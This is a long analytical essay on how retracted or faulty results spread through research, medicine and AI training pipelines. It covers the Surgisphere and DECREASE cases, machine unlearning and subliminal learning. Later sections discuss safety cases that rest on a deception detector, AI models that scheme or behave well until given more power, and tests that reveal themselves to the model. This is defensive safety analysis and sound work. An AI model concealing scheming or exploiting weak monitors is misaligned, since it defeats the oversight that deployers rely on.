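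When given the full text of sound papers, the models made only 55 false claims of retraction in about 49,000 answers. So they would mostly err by letting retracted work through, and would rarely reject sound work. Because the models tended to miss the same retracted papers, a vote among them would help less than one might expect.

Tools that search the internet did better, but not well. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free tools in mid-2025 on 15 retracted papers. For each paper, they asked for an overview of the topic, relevant articles and a summary of the paper, then asked whether it had been retracted and why. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for eight papers. None of the three tools designed for research did so for any paper.

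Part of the problem is the data these tools search. According to Stade and Williams, OpenAIRE, a large European index of research, has no field for retraction status. But even when the data includes a warning, a tool may omit it from its answer. In tests by aarontay, described in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, one tool's database listed a paper as retracted, but its written answer didn't mention the retraction. OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro summarized an uploaded paper without a warning even though "RETRACTED" was stamped across the page.

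An AI tool may use few retracted papers even if it doesn't check for retractions. In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, researchers asked AI tools questions based on 93 retracted papers about stem cells. ChatGPT-4o drew on retracted papers in 74 answers and DeepSeek in only one. ChatGPT was also the best at finding the paper behind each question, so DeepSeek may have used fewer retracted papers because it didn't find them.

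Today's strongest models are newer than these and may do better, but no model's training data can include a retraction issued after the data was collected. It is safer to have ordinary software look up every paper's DOI in the database and attach the warning.

*Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes scoring AI research systems on this:

R = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning) / (all citations used as support).

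If two of a report's 40 supporting citations are to retracted papers and carry no warning, the report scores 0.95, whether those papers support a side remark or the main conclusion. The score also doesn't count indirect dependence on retracted work. An agent's report could score 1 if it cited one of the 847 reviews but none of the retracted trials in that review.

### What a notice for software would need

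A pipeline can go further than a journal because it can hold back every result that depends on a faulty one until somebody has dealt with the notice. This works only if the notice contains more than the word "retracted". Suppose the invented script L has a bug that makes it read only the first 50 messages of a conversation.

| Part of the notice | Invented notice about L | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
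| Exact version | Version 1, identified by its hash | Work built on a fixed version stays in use |
| Faulty part | The step that reads each conversation | Users can see which outputs might be wrong |
| Reason | A programming error; the conversations are sound | The team can recompute instead of collecting new data |
| Replacement | Version 2, identified by its hash | Recomputing can start at once |
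| Known to be unaffected | Labels for conversations of up to 50 messages | Users who needed only those labels can keep their results |

DOIs don't always identify a version. Journals sometimes publish a corrected paper under the DOI of the one it replaces, and Thornhill warns that a careless reading of the database would then mark the replacement as retracted. Among data repositories, Figshare gives a changed dataset a new DOI, while Dryad keeps the old one.

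The last row would save the most work, but ordinary notices often include nothing like it. The National Academies' *Statement on Publication of New Report* (2026) is a small exception. The academies had postponed their report on retractions because some references gave authors' first names incorrectly. They identified the faulty part, checked all the citations, and reported that the errors didn't affect the references' relevance.

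In the invented example, an outside group that used only short conversations from D could keep its results without rerunning anything. Detector P would still be invalid, because it was trained on conversations of every length. The notice should also distinguish "unaffected" from "not yet checked", and software should treat a blank entry as "not yet checked".

The statement that short conversations are unaffected could be wrong, so it belongs in the dependency graph, as a bug report does, with arrows to every result kept because of it.

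## Decisions already taken on the bad result

A pipeline can replace a faulty dataset or score with a corrected one if the notice is detailed enough. But a decision has effects outside the record. If a doctor gives a patient the wrong drug because of a faulty trial, rerunning the analysis can show what the doctor should have done, but the patient has already taken the drug.

The people responsible can compensate for some of the harm and decide again. By then the situation has changed, partly because of the original decision, so they are making a new choice rather than repeating the old one with better numbers. Reversing a decision took nine days in one medical case and almost eleven years in another.

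### A trial that paused for nine days

On May 22, 2020, *The Lancet* published a study of hospital records that linked hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that doctors were trying against COVID-19, to more deaths and heart problems. Surgisphere, a little-known company, had supplied the data. The World Health Organization (WHO) was testing the same drug in Solidarity, a trial of several treatments that involved over 400 hospitals in 35 countries, according to The BMJ. On May 25, WHO announced that it had temporarily halted the hydroxychloroquine part of the trial while a group reviewed the evidence, including the trial's own data, according to Kazinform's *WHO temporarily pauses hydroxychloroquine study due to safety concerns*.

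More than 200 scientists had meanwhile questioned the study, according to BloombergQuint's *WHO to Restart Hydroxychloroquine Trial as Risks Questioned*. WHO let the hydroxychloroquine part of its trial resume on June 3, after the trial's safety board reviewed the data. A day later, three of the study's authors retracted it, saying they could "no longer vouch for the veracity of the primary data sources," GeekWire reported.

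WHO could lift the pause before the retraction because it didn't need to know whether Surgisphere's data were real. Solidarity had assigned patients to treatments at random and recorded who died, so the safety board could check directly for the supposed harm. Lifting the pause was also easy because the hospitals were still running the rest of the trial.

Two weeks later, WHO stopped giving the drug to new patients in the trial after all. WHO's *Coronavirus disease (COVID-19)* (2020) reports that Solidarity and a British trial, Recovery, had both found that it didn't reduce deaths. These results were a good reason to stop, unlike the retracted ones.

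### A guideline that took almost eleven years

Beta-blockers are drugs that slow the heart. In 1999, DECREASE I, a trial of only 112 patients led by the Dutch cardiologist Don Poldermans, suggested that starting them before surgery protected patients with heart problems. In the month after the operation, 3.4% of patients on the drug had a heart attack or died of heart problems, compared with 34% of the others, according to Science's *Suspect drug research blamed for massive death toll* (2014). In 2008, a trial of over 8,000 patients called POISE found that the drugs prevented heart attacks but led to more strokes and deaths.

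Poldermans published another favourable trial, DECREASE IV, in 2009. He also chaired the panel that wrote that year's European Society of Cardiology guideline. The guideline strongly recommended starting beta-blockers before high-risk surgery in patients with heart disease. *Perioperative β blockade* (Cole and Francis, 2014) traces what happened to the guideline up to 2014, and The Hospitalist, a medical magazine, reported the last step.

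| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 2011 | Erasmus University dismisses Poldermans and reports invented data in the DECREASE studies. The society says it is confident in its guidelines. |
| March 2013 | The society agrees to publish a revised guideline in summer 2014. |
| July 2013 | Francis, Cole and colleagues combine the remaining trials and find 27% more deaths among patients who started the drugs. |
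| August 2013 | The society advises doctors to decide case by case. |
| August 2014 | The new guideline says the benefit is "less well established". |
| 2022 | A further guideline says that doctors should not routinely start the drugs before surgery. |

The society normally reviewed its guidelines every four years, and it kept the old advice while it looked into the problem. This was easier to defend because the validity of the DECREASE I trial was still unclear. The university had left the trial out of the first investigation because it was more than ten years old, and a later inquiry couldn't identify the patients to check their records. The editor of the society's journal said that "a firm statement was intentionally avoided" because of this uncertainty. WHO had suspended treatment when it was in doubt, whereas the society left its recommendation to treat in place.

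Secrecy may also have slowed the correction. An unnamed source at the society told Cole and Francis that the experts who write its guidelines sign a confidentiality agreement. The version Cole and Francis found online had no clause that let an expert raise the alarm.

The DECREASE trials proved hard to remove from the evidence. The 2014 guideline said that it excluded them, but it relied on meta-analyses that included them. It cited six studies for the benefit of adjusting the dose to reach a target heart rate. Four had recorded no relevant events, and the other two were DECREASE I and IV. *Beta-Blocker Use in Patients Undergoing Non-Cardiac Surgery* (Herrera Hernández, Abreu and colleagues, 2024) still included both trials among its 28 studies, and its table reports the benefits without a warning.

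Other organizations had also made decisions based on DECREASE I. *Quantity Over Quality* describes how American bodies added the use of beta-blockers before surgery to a list of safe practices and to their measures of the quality of care. A correction to the European guideline wouldn't automatically change these decisions.

### How many people died

Nobody knows how many deaths the guideline caused. *Use of β blockers during surgery may have caused 10 000 deaths* (Hawkes, August 2013) reported an estimate of up to 10,000 in the UK. In January 2014, Cole and Francis published an article that put the possible toll across Europe at about 800,000 over five years. The *European Heart Journal* removed it within 48 hours because it had not been peer reviewed.

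Francis explained the calculation in a comment on Retraction Watch's *Quickest withdrawal ever?* (2014). Europe has about 40 million operations a year, and about 1.9% of the patients die, which is 760,000 deaths. If the drugs raise the risk by 27%, they account for 0.27/1.27, or 21%, of deaths among the people who take them. Applying that share to all 760,000 gives about 160,000 deaths a year.

Most surgical patients, however, were not candidates for the treatment. Another commenter pointed out that if a fifth of operations are major and half of those patients are at high risk, the total falls tenfold, to about 80,000. The trial results offer another check. NEJM Journal Watch (2013) reported 162 deaths among 5,264 patients on beta-blockers and 129 among 5,265 on a placebo, or about one extra death for every 160 patients treated. At that rate, 800,000 deaths would require about 128 million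 people to have started the drugs, which is nearly two thirds of everyone who had an operation in those five years and far more than the guideline recommended treating.

The 27% is also uncertain. Its margin of error ran from 1% to 60%, which alone would put the total anywhere from about 38,000 to 1.4 million. The European Society of Cardiology's *Beta Blockers and Perioperative Care* (2014) objected that the figure came mostly from POISE, which used high doses and started them just before surgery. Cole and Francis replied that the doses were conventional. More recent combined results from 16 trials suggest 17% more deaths, but the range runs from 11% fewer to 54% more, so the drugs may not have raised the death rate.

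The guideline probably did some harm, but the 800,000 figure is almost certainly far too high. A better estimate would need a record of which patients started the drugs because of the guideline.

### A paper that spread during a confidential review

In November 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted a paper about an AI tool for discovering materials at a company with over 1,000 researchers. He reported that researchers with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents, according to The Decoder's *MIT says a high-profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be trusted*. The economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor had praised the work. According to Futurism, a computer scientist asked them in January 2025 how the tool worked, and they took their concerns to MIT.

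MIT began a confidential review of the paper in early February and announced on May 16 that it had no confidence in the data or the findings (*Assuring an accurate research record*, 2025). By then the paper had already entered policy debate. Stanford University's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* lists references to it by the European Central Bank, dated April 1, and by the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which advises the US Congress. The CRS brief, *Case Studies of How Generative Artificial Intelligence is Changing Work* (2025), appeared on March 27, seven weeks after the review began, and summarized three studies. On the day of MIT's statement, CRS updated the brief to cover only two, presumably leaving out the paper MIT had reviewed.

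The repair was quick, but it might have been unnecessary if MIT had issued a public warning in February. Universities have good reasons to keep accusations confidential, because an accusation can ruin a student who did nothing wrong. A notice like a journal's expression of concern would have been less damaging, though not harmless.

MIT also couldn't withdraw the paper. It understood that only the author could ask arXiv, the website hosting the paper, to do that. He hadn't, so MIT asked arXiv to mark the paper as withdrawn.

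### People keep using what they know is wrong

*A widely shared AI productivity paper was retracted*, an online forum post, advised readers to "undo any 'updates'" they had made because of the MIT paper. Psychologists have found that people are bad at undoing such updates.

In 1975, Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard asked students to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, then gave them invented scores. Even after the researchers explained that the scores were made up, students who had received high scores still rated their ability higher than those who had received low ones. The effect mostly disappeared when the researchers also described how false impressions tend to persist.

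In a 1994 experiment by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. They read early on that a closet contained paint and gas cylinders, and later that the closet had been empty. Many readers remembered the correction but still used the paint and gas to explain details such as the thick smoke. They did so less often when the messages also gave arson as an alternative cause.

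Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky combined 32 studies in a 2020 analysis and found that corrections did not fully remove the influence of false information, though the remaining effect was small on average. Most such experiments use short stories in which the participants have no stake, so a researcher who has spent a year defending a result may find it harder to give up than those participants did.

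In the invented lie-detector example, the notice about the faulty score, S, should therefore replace the old explanation with a new one. "P scored well because it had learned the labelling script's mistakes" would probably work better than "S is withdrawn". The team could also ask someone who never saw the old score to make the new decision.

### Work that nobody did

Other researchers usually build on a false positive, and some of them may notice the error when their experiments fail. A false negative ends a line of research, so there is little later work to trace and little chance that anyone will discover the mistake.

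Suppose a pipeline tests 1,000 ideas, 50 of which are good. If the test recognizes 80% of the good ideas, the pipeline keeps 40 and drops 10. If a bug lowers that rate to 40%, it keeps 20 and drops 30. Later experiments will test the ideas it kept, but the 30 good ones it dropped will be mixed in with more than 900 bad ones, with nothing to draw attention to them.

Decision K, to drop the rival detector, has the same problem. A dependency graph can lead from S to K only if somebody recorded K, and people often don't record a decision to stop. Software teams sometimes record design choices in short notes called architecture decision records, and a research team could do the same.

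| Part of the record | Entry for K (all invented) |
|---|---|
| Decision | Stop work on the rival detector |
| Reason | P scored 0.81 and the rival 0.80 on the held-back transcripts |
| Reopen if | Anyone withdraws either score, or the order changes |
| Saved for later | The rival's code, its trained version and its old verdicts |
| Who reviews it | Someone who didn't develop P |

When the team reports the bug in the labelling script, the software withdraws S and puts K on a list of decisions to review. It shouldn't automatically restart work on the rival, since the corrected scores may still favour P. If the team saved the rival's verdicts, it can compare them with the corrected labels in minutes. If many ideas were dropped, the team can use the recorded scores to first retest the ones that only just failed.

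Comparing today's detectors could mislead the team. If it spent six months improving P and none improving the rival, P may now be better even though the rival was the more promising choice. The team should judge K by comparing the versions it had at the time. It should then ask how much each detector would improve with further work when deciding what to do next.

People outside the team may also have avoided the rival because they heard that it had failed. If the team publishes the ideas it dropped and why it dropped them, outsiders can see when a reason no longer holds.

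### Errors that reach a safety assessment

Perhaps the most serious decision that could rest on AI-generated research is whether to deploy a powerful AI system. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a plan in which AI agents study whether their successors are safe. The agents and human researchers combine the findings into an overall safety assessment of how likely it is that the next agent isn't scheming, or pursuing a hidden goal. If that probability is high enough, people deploy the agent, which then helps to assess the one after it.

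Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could end in disaster even if none of the agents doing the research is scheming. Researchers can't safely put a powerful model in a position to cause serious harm and watch what it does. So they have to use indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge how much they can infer from it about the powerful model. There are no clear criteria for checking this judgement, and people may get it wrong in consistent ways.

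If people reward agents for research that looks correct, the mistakes that survive training will tend to be those that reviewers miss. Agents also make mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make and may not look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. Agents may eventually design the measures of safety too, and a flaw in one would affect all the research that uses it.

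The other part of the argument is that papers provide much weaker combined evidence if they share an assumption that could be false. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has a 10% chance of scheming before any tests. Ten papers then give reassuring results, each three times as likely if the model is safe as if it is scheming. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 1 in 530,000. But suppose they all share an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and that if it is false, the results would look just as reassuring for a scheming model. The chance of scheming is then about 1.1%, almost 6,000 times higher. A hundred more papers with the same assumption would leave it at about 1.1%.

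Scientists usually find such mistakes through later experiments. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon the idea. But in alignment research, a false assessment could lead people to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

People may trust AI-generated research less if they know it contains errors. They would then waste much of the research, but wouldn't become falsely confident. Discounting the research this way helps with scattered mistakes, but it helps less when many papers share a wrong assumption, because a reader who gives each paper half as much weight can still become overconfident if there are enough papers. Companies that want to release a product may also be slow to discount the research.

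### Withdrawing one evaluation

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Suppose a company has deployed an AI system whose safety case relies on two tests. The company requires the estimated risk of scheming to be below 1%.

| Evidence that still counts (all invented) | Estimated risk of scheming |
|---|---|
| Neither test | 20% |
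| People tried to provoke deception and found none | 4.8% |
| That test, and the detector P found no deception either | 0.5% |

When the team withdraws P, the estimate rises to 4.8%. If the people in the other test used P to choose which conversations to read, their result may not count either, which would put the estimate back at 20%. The company no longer has the grounds on which it approved the deployment, although it hasn't learned that its system is scheming.

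The safety case should then lose its approved status at once, and the company should restrict the system while it looks for other evidence. It could take away the system's access to sensitive tools, have people approve its actions, or switch it off. Ideally, the company should choose its response to each possible loss of evidence before deployment, when nobody is under pressure to keep the product running. It should also review what the system did in the meantime, especially if the system helped to assess its successor.

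Developers in other industries usually write a safety case before release and seldom revise it. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (Carmen Cârlan and colleagues, 2024) proposes software that keeps the case up to date. The software connects claims to measurements called safety performance indicators, and prompts a review when a measurement shows that a claim may no longer hold. This would catch a rise in the number of harmful answers, for example. But if P produces the measurement, the measurement could look normal for as long as P misses the deception. The software would therefore also need to respond to retraction notices, including those for data and programs several steps upstream.

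Bowkis and colleagues mention Bayesian belief networks, diagrams that show how the probability of each claim depends on others, as a way to map shared sources of error. Withdrawing one test could then automatically lower confidence in related tests, as long as somebody has noticed the source of error they share.

### Whether staged deployment solves the problem

The strongest reply to Bowkis and colleagues is that a company doesn't have to trust its safety assessment completely. It can release a system with limited powers to a few users, watch for problems, and expand the release only if things go well. If the assessment was wrong, the company finds out while the damage is small and goes back to the previous system. This would restore much of the feedback that alignment research lacks.

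The reply is convincing for ordinary faults. Suppose a system does something harmful once in 100,000 conversations. A trial with 10,000 conversations has only about a 10% chance of including the harm, but one with 300,000 has a 95% chance. The company can make the early stages large enough to find any fault that occurs above a chosen rate, provided it recognizes the fault when it happens.

A system that behaves well until it has more power would pass every early stage, however long the company waited and however many conversations the system had, because the fault would never show in a limited release. Some actions are also irreversible even on a small scale. For example, a company can't switch off copies of a model that other people have downloaded.

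Leniency at the first stage may also be a mistake. A company will probably use a new agent inside its own laboratories before giving it to customers, and in the plan Bowkis and colleagues describe, the agent's work there includes research on its successor. That research would remain if the company later withdrew the agent, so the company would have to label everything the agent produced and keep it out of the next safety assessment until somebody had checked it by other means.

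Staged deployment is most useful when the checks at each stage don't depend on the evidence that justified the release. WHO could quickly dismiss the Surgisphere paper's warning because it had death counts from its own trial. A company that used P both to approve a system and to monitor it would have no independent check, and could expand the release several times without noticing anything wrong.

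## Models already trained with the bad result

In the invented lie-detector example, the team can withdraw the detector P within seconds and retrain it in ten hours. Neither step changes M, the model whose training transcripts the team filtered with P. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, in small steps, each building on the earlier ones. What M learned from one transcript is mixed into parameters that M also uses for everything else, so the team can't delete it separately.

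### How an error gets into a model

The simplest way for a bad result to affect a model is through text in its training data. If M was trained on a report that P beats the rival detector, M may repeat the claim. The team can search the data for the report but may miss summaries that word the claim differently.

An error can also affect which examples a model learns from and how those examples are labelled. Suppose, as before, that the labelling script, L, reads only a conversation's first 50 messages. If the AI lies in message 80, L labels the conversation "honest", and P learns to accept others like it. If message 60 reveals that an apparent lie in message 10 was part of a game, L labels the conversation "deceptive", and P learns to reject others like it. M has therefore learned from late lies that a sound filter would have removed and missed honest conversations that such a filter would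 have kept.

Suppose a comparison of P's old and new verdicts shows that the old P wrongly kept 2,000 transcripts and wrongly dropped 3,000. The 2,000 form a forget set, a list of training examples whose effect the team wants to remove. Most machine unlearning methods, which try to remove such effects without a full retraining, need a forget set. The 3,000 can't go in it because M wasn't trained on them. As a separate repair, the team would have to train M on them.

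An error can also affect decisions about the training itself. The team might have rewarded M whenever P judged its answer honest, or chosen a setting because it gave the best score on P. No training example is wrong, so there are none to list, but the decision influenced every later adjustment to M. To check a setting, the team can correct the scores and see whether it would still choose the same one. If so, early cutoff applies and M can stay as it is. It is harder to show that faulty rewards made no difference, because P gave M a separate one for each answer.

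### Retraining from the start or from a checkpoint

Retraining M from scratch takes 500 hours in the example, but it can correct every kind of error above. The team removes the 2,000 transcripts, adds the 3,000, and replaces any reward or setting that came from the old P.

The new M will still learn from any bad data left in its training set. Goel (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, studied models trained on manipulated or incorrect data when the developer has found only some of the bad examples. Most unlearning methods worked only if most of the bad data had been identified, and so did retraining without the identified examples. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) points out that a retrained model, which researchers usually treat as the ideal, is therefore not the ideal in such cases. If the lie-detector team had found 200 bad transcripts by spot checks,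 the new M would be trained on the other 1,800. Because the team knows that the cause is L, it can find nearly all the bad transcripts by rerunning the corrected tools.

Developers often save copies of a model's parameters, called checkpoints, during training. If the team added the filtered transcripts only after hour 400, it can restore a checkpoint from that point and redo the last 100 hours. This works as well as retraining from scratch, as long as nothing before hour 400 depended on the bug. The team also has to repeat any good training that came later, such as training in writing code. If the team started using the filtered transcripts in the first hour, it has no clean checkpoint to restore.

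Saved checkpoints are of little use without a record of the data and settings used to train each one. With that record, a program could find the latest checkpoint unaffected by the error as soon as a retraction notice arrives.

### Training in shards

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) proposed setting up training in advance so that removing data later requires less retraining. The method, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), divides the data into S shards and trains a separate model on each. The models' answers are then combined by vote. If an example is later found to be bad, the developer has to retrain only the model trained on it, which takes about 1/S of the time needed to retrain them all.

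Each shard also has R slices. Training starts with one slice and adds the others one at a time, saving a checkpoint before each addition. To remove an example, the developer restarts training from the checkpoint saved just before its slice was added. In the best case, the example is in the last slice, and shards and slices together make retraining (R + 1)S/2 times faster. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, that is 510 times faster, so a repair to M would take about one hour instead of 500 hours.

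The average saving is much smaller. Each step trains on all the slices so far, so the later steps take the most time, and most repairs have to repeat them. For an example in a random slice, the expected share of the shard's training to redo is

2/3 + 1/(3R),

or about 67% with 50 slices. Slicing alone therefore saves at most a third of the time on average, and the 20 shards provide most of the benefit.

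That benefit shrinks quickly when the bad examples are spread across shards. If K bad examples fall at random into S shards, the expected share of shards to retrain is 1 − (1 − 1/S)ᴷ. The figures below apply this formula to M with 20 shards and no slices.

| Bad transcripts (invented) | Expected hours of retraining, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25 |
| 10 | 201 |
| 20 | 321 |
| 60 | 477 |
| 2,000 | 500 |

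Bourtoule and colleagues likewise found that sharding stops saving time at about three bad examples per shard. They designed SISA for people who ask a company to delete their personal data. Such requests are few compared with the size of the dataset, but a bug in a widely used script affects examples in every shard.

They also suggest grouping the data that people are most likely to withdraw. A research pipeline could put everything one tool selected or labeled into the same shard, so that a fault in the tool spoils only one model. But that model would be trained on only one kind of data, and the others would be trained without it, which could make the models' votes worse.

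Sharding reduces accuracy because each model learns from less data. Bourtoule and colleagues found that it made repairs 4.63 and 2.45 times faster on two simple tasks, while accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a harder test with 1,000 kinds of image, repairs were only 1.36 times faster, and the share of images with the right answer among the top five guesses fell by 19 points. Starting every shard from the same pretrained model made the drop in accuracy smaller on another image test, but an error in that shared model would affect all the shards.

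SISA also has to be in place before training starts. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues note in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) that nobody can convert an existing model such as Llama 3 405B to this kind of training, and that such methods are very expensive for large generative models.

### Approximate unlearning

Changing the finished model is the option that takes the least compute. One common method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by adjusting the parameters to make each example in the forget set less likely. Developers often also train the model on material it should keep, to limit the damage to its other abilities.

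If the original data are gone, the team may still be able to use examples of the same fault. Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025), in *Subtract the Corruption*, briefly train the faulty model on a small stand-in set to make the fault worse, then move the parameters in the opposite direction. If θ stands for the original parameters, θ′ for the parameters after the extra training, and α for the size of the correction, the repaired model is

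θ − α(θ′ − θ).

For M, the team could write a few hundred long conversations with late lies. But the extra training would also teach M about long conversations in general, so subtracting it could make M worse at those. The team would have to choose α carefully and also test M on honest long conversations.

Neither method guarantees that M ends up like a model that never saw the bad data. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports that models that seemed to have forgotten a fact often answered correctly when the question was reworded or came after unrelated questions. It therefore counts a fact as forgotten only if the model fails on every version of the question. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) found that facts also leaked through questions that need several steps of reasoning.

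Further training can bring forgotten material back, even if the new data don't contain it. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, made a model forget ten of 200 invented authors, then trained it on one of two harmless sets of questions. The first set asked about other facts from the ten authors' lives. The second asked for the names of different authors, in the same form as the forgotten questions about names. The second set brought back more of the forgotten names. In one comparison, it brought some back after a few updates, while the first set brought back none. Unlearning the original questions in many different wordings largely prevented this.

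This is a problem for M because a team usually keeps training a model, often on data in the same format. New transcripts could bring back what M learned from the old ones, even if the new ones contain no lies.

In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026), none of the unlearning methods tested withstood deliberate retraining. Within 200 training steps, the models regained nearly all of their lost performance on questions about biological hazards. But reapplying the same unlearning update lowered that performance again and took little computation, so a developer who controls the model can repeat the update after each round of training.

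Newer unlearning methods hold up better against further training. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) found that existing methods mostly alter the dominant patterns in a model's internal representations, which further training easily restores. Its own method changes weaker patterns, and less of the removed information returns. The method in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) also resisted relearning better than several older methods, but not as well as retraining the model.

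Most of these tests check whether a model can still recall a fact, such as a name, which is easy to measure. M may instead have learned to lie late in long conversations. To check whether unlearning removed this tendency, the team would need many long conversations and a reliable way to detect lies, which it lacked to begin with.

### Removing data and suppressing answers

Bogen and colleagues argue that people expect two different things from unlearning. Removal means that certain data had no influence on the model's parameters, while suppression means that the model doesn't produce certain output. Neither guarantees the other. A model that has stopped repeating a false finding may still rely on it when planning an experiment. And a model that was never trained on the finding may infer it from similar material, or read it in a user's message and use it as if it had learned it in training.

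Removal also works only on particular examples, which someone has to choose. Bogen and colleagues use Spider-Man as an example. Deleting every copyrighted picture of him may leave in photographs of people in costume, but deleting everything to do with spiders, comics and the colours red and blue will damage the model. It is similarly unclear what counts as part of a scientific claim. If the team deleted every text that mentions P, it would also lose sound work that discusses P's faults.

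If a claim turned out to be wrong, the team could train M on the correction instead of trying to make it forget the claim. This may be the better goal because M, like an agent restarted with a clean context, is safer if it has information about the retraction. Training on the correction doesn't help with habits that M learned from badly chosen data.

### Withdrawing the model

Whichever repair the team chooses, the team can take M out of use in the meantime and may decide never to bring M back. MemoRepair, by Zhao and colleagues, follows a similar rule for an agent's learned skills. It uses unlearning to repair a skill only if the records show what to forget and what to keep, and otherwise removes the skill.

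Regulators have also forced companies to delete models. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled a case against Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app and had misled users about face recognition. The settlement required the company to delete photos from closed accounts and the face recognition models it had developed with users' photos. In 2022, an FTC settlement with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, required the company to destroy any algorithms derived from data it had illegally collected from children.

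These orders are a precedent for treating a model as downstream of its data, but the FTC issued them because it didn't want the companies to benefit from data they should not have had, whether or not the models worked well. A research team has more freedom and could keep M for a task that the bug can't affect.

### Students, synthetic data and judges

By the time the team withdraws M, other models may have learned from it. Developers often use distillation, which trains a smaller model (the student) to imitate a larger one (the teacher). They also use models to write training data and to score other models' answers. Any model trained using M in one of these ways is downstream of both M and L.

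Reading the data a student received from M may not show whether the student is affected. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues describe and repeat the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). The researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output containing more than numbers and separators, and train a student on the rest. In some cases, the student then names cats as its favourite animal far more often than it did before training.

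The effect depends heavily on how the student learns. Nief and colleagues mostly used LoRA, which trains a small addition to the model and leaves the original parameters unchanged. The effect was strongest with medium-sized additions and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. In one test, a student trained with the line "You are ChatGPT, created by OpenAI" named a wolf in 97.9% of its answers when the same line was present. With a line that called it Qwen, it did so in 0.9%, compared with 8.9% before training. A team that tested a student with only one set of instructions could easily miss the problem.

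Transfer also seems to require that the teacher and student share a base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) trained students on numbers from a teacher in a different model family and found no transfer. Qwen students with an OLMo teacher that loved cats chose cats 1.2% of the time, against 2.0% without the training. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students with the same base model as their teacher also picked up related preferences, and often gained more of these than of the teacher's own preference. Testing a student only for the teacher's known fault may therefore miss other faults.

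A judge can pass on a preference without writing anything that the student reads. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), small student models wrote lists of made-up syllables or numbers. The researchers gave a judge a favourite animal and had it score the lists, and training made high-scoring lists more likely. They then compared each student with another whose judge preferred a different animal. In 17 of 46 combinations of model, judge, type of list and pair of animals, the student clearly shifted towards its judge's animal.

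The shifts were small, and in several combinations the animal the student named when asked hardly changed. But when the judges favored rude, harsh or persuasive answers, some of that preference carried over to the students' answers. Kim and Choi detected no transfer from judges of a different model family.

This suggests that the team should first check the students of M that share its base model, even if their training data look clean. For M's other descendants, the team can concentrate on visible errors, since any student can learn a false statement that M wrote into its training data. To do this, a pipeline has to record each model's base, teachers and judges, and the source of any synthetic data. Using a judge from a different family is also an easy precaution.

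### If a benchmark for automated alignment research proved faulty

AI agents already train other models based on measurements that could be wrong. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on reducing ten faults in small open-weight models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, and submitted the model to a separate program that scored it on three to five benchmarks. According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score.

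Here the benchmarks serve as the reward, since they determine which methods are kept. For each benchmark, the program calculates the share of the gap that the method closed. It then takes the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n shares. In an invented example, a method closes 90%, 80% and 70% of the gap on three deception benchmarks, so its score is (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7)^(1/3), or 80%. Correcting the last figure to 10% would lower the score to 42%, and correcting it to zero would make the whole score zero.

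Before using a benchmark, the researchers inspected about 25 of its examples and 25 answers from a model. The benchmarks had about 200 examples on average. If ten of 200 examples had wrong labels, a random sample of 25 would include none of them about a quarter of the time.

Suppose somebody finds such a fault in one of the deception benchmarks after the agents have finished. The researchers would have to do the following:

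1. Score the saved models again on the corrected benchmark. With about 150 methods and a limit of half an hour per benchmark, this takes up to 75 hours of computing.
2. Check whether they would still have used the same model. They had picked models that did badly enough on the benchmarks to leave room for improvement.
3. Run the search again if the scores have changed much. The agents read a shared leaderboard and built on each other's code, so a wrong score early on could have influenced every later method.
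4. Choose the best method again and repeat the tests on it, including those on larger models.
5. Score the methods that human researchers had proposed for comparison.

Repeating the search would be affordable. Chen and colleagues put the cost of running an agent at about $4 an hour, so running five agents for 48 hours costs about $960, plus the computing for training. Rescoring the old models is cheaper, but it can't show which methods the agents would have tried if the leaderboard had been right.

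Some conclusions could hold without any of this work. The researchers also tested the chosen methods on a benchmark the agents never saw, and with Petri, a tool in which one AI model tries to provoke bad behaviour in another over several turns. Those tests are separate evidence that the chosen methods reduce deception. There is no such evidence for the claim that the agents beat the human researchers, because that claim depends on the scores from the faulty benchmark.

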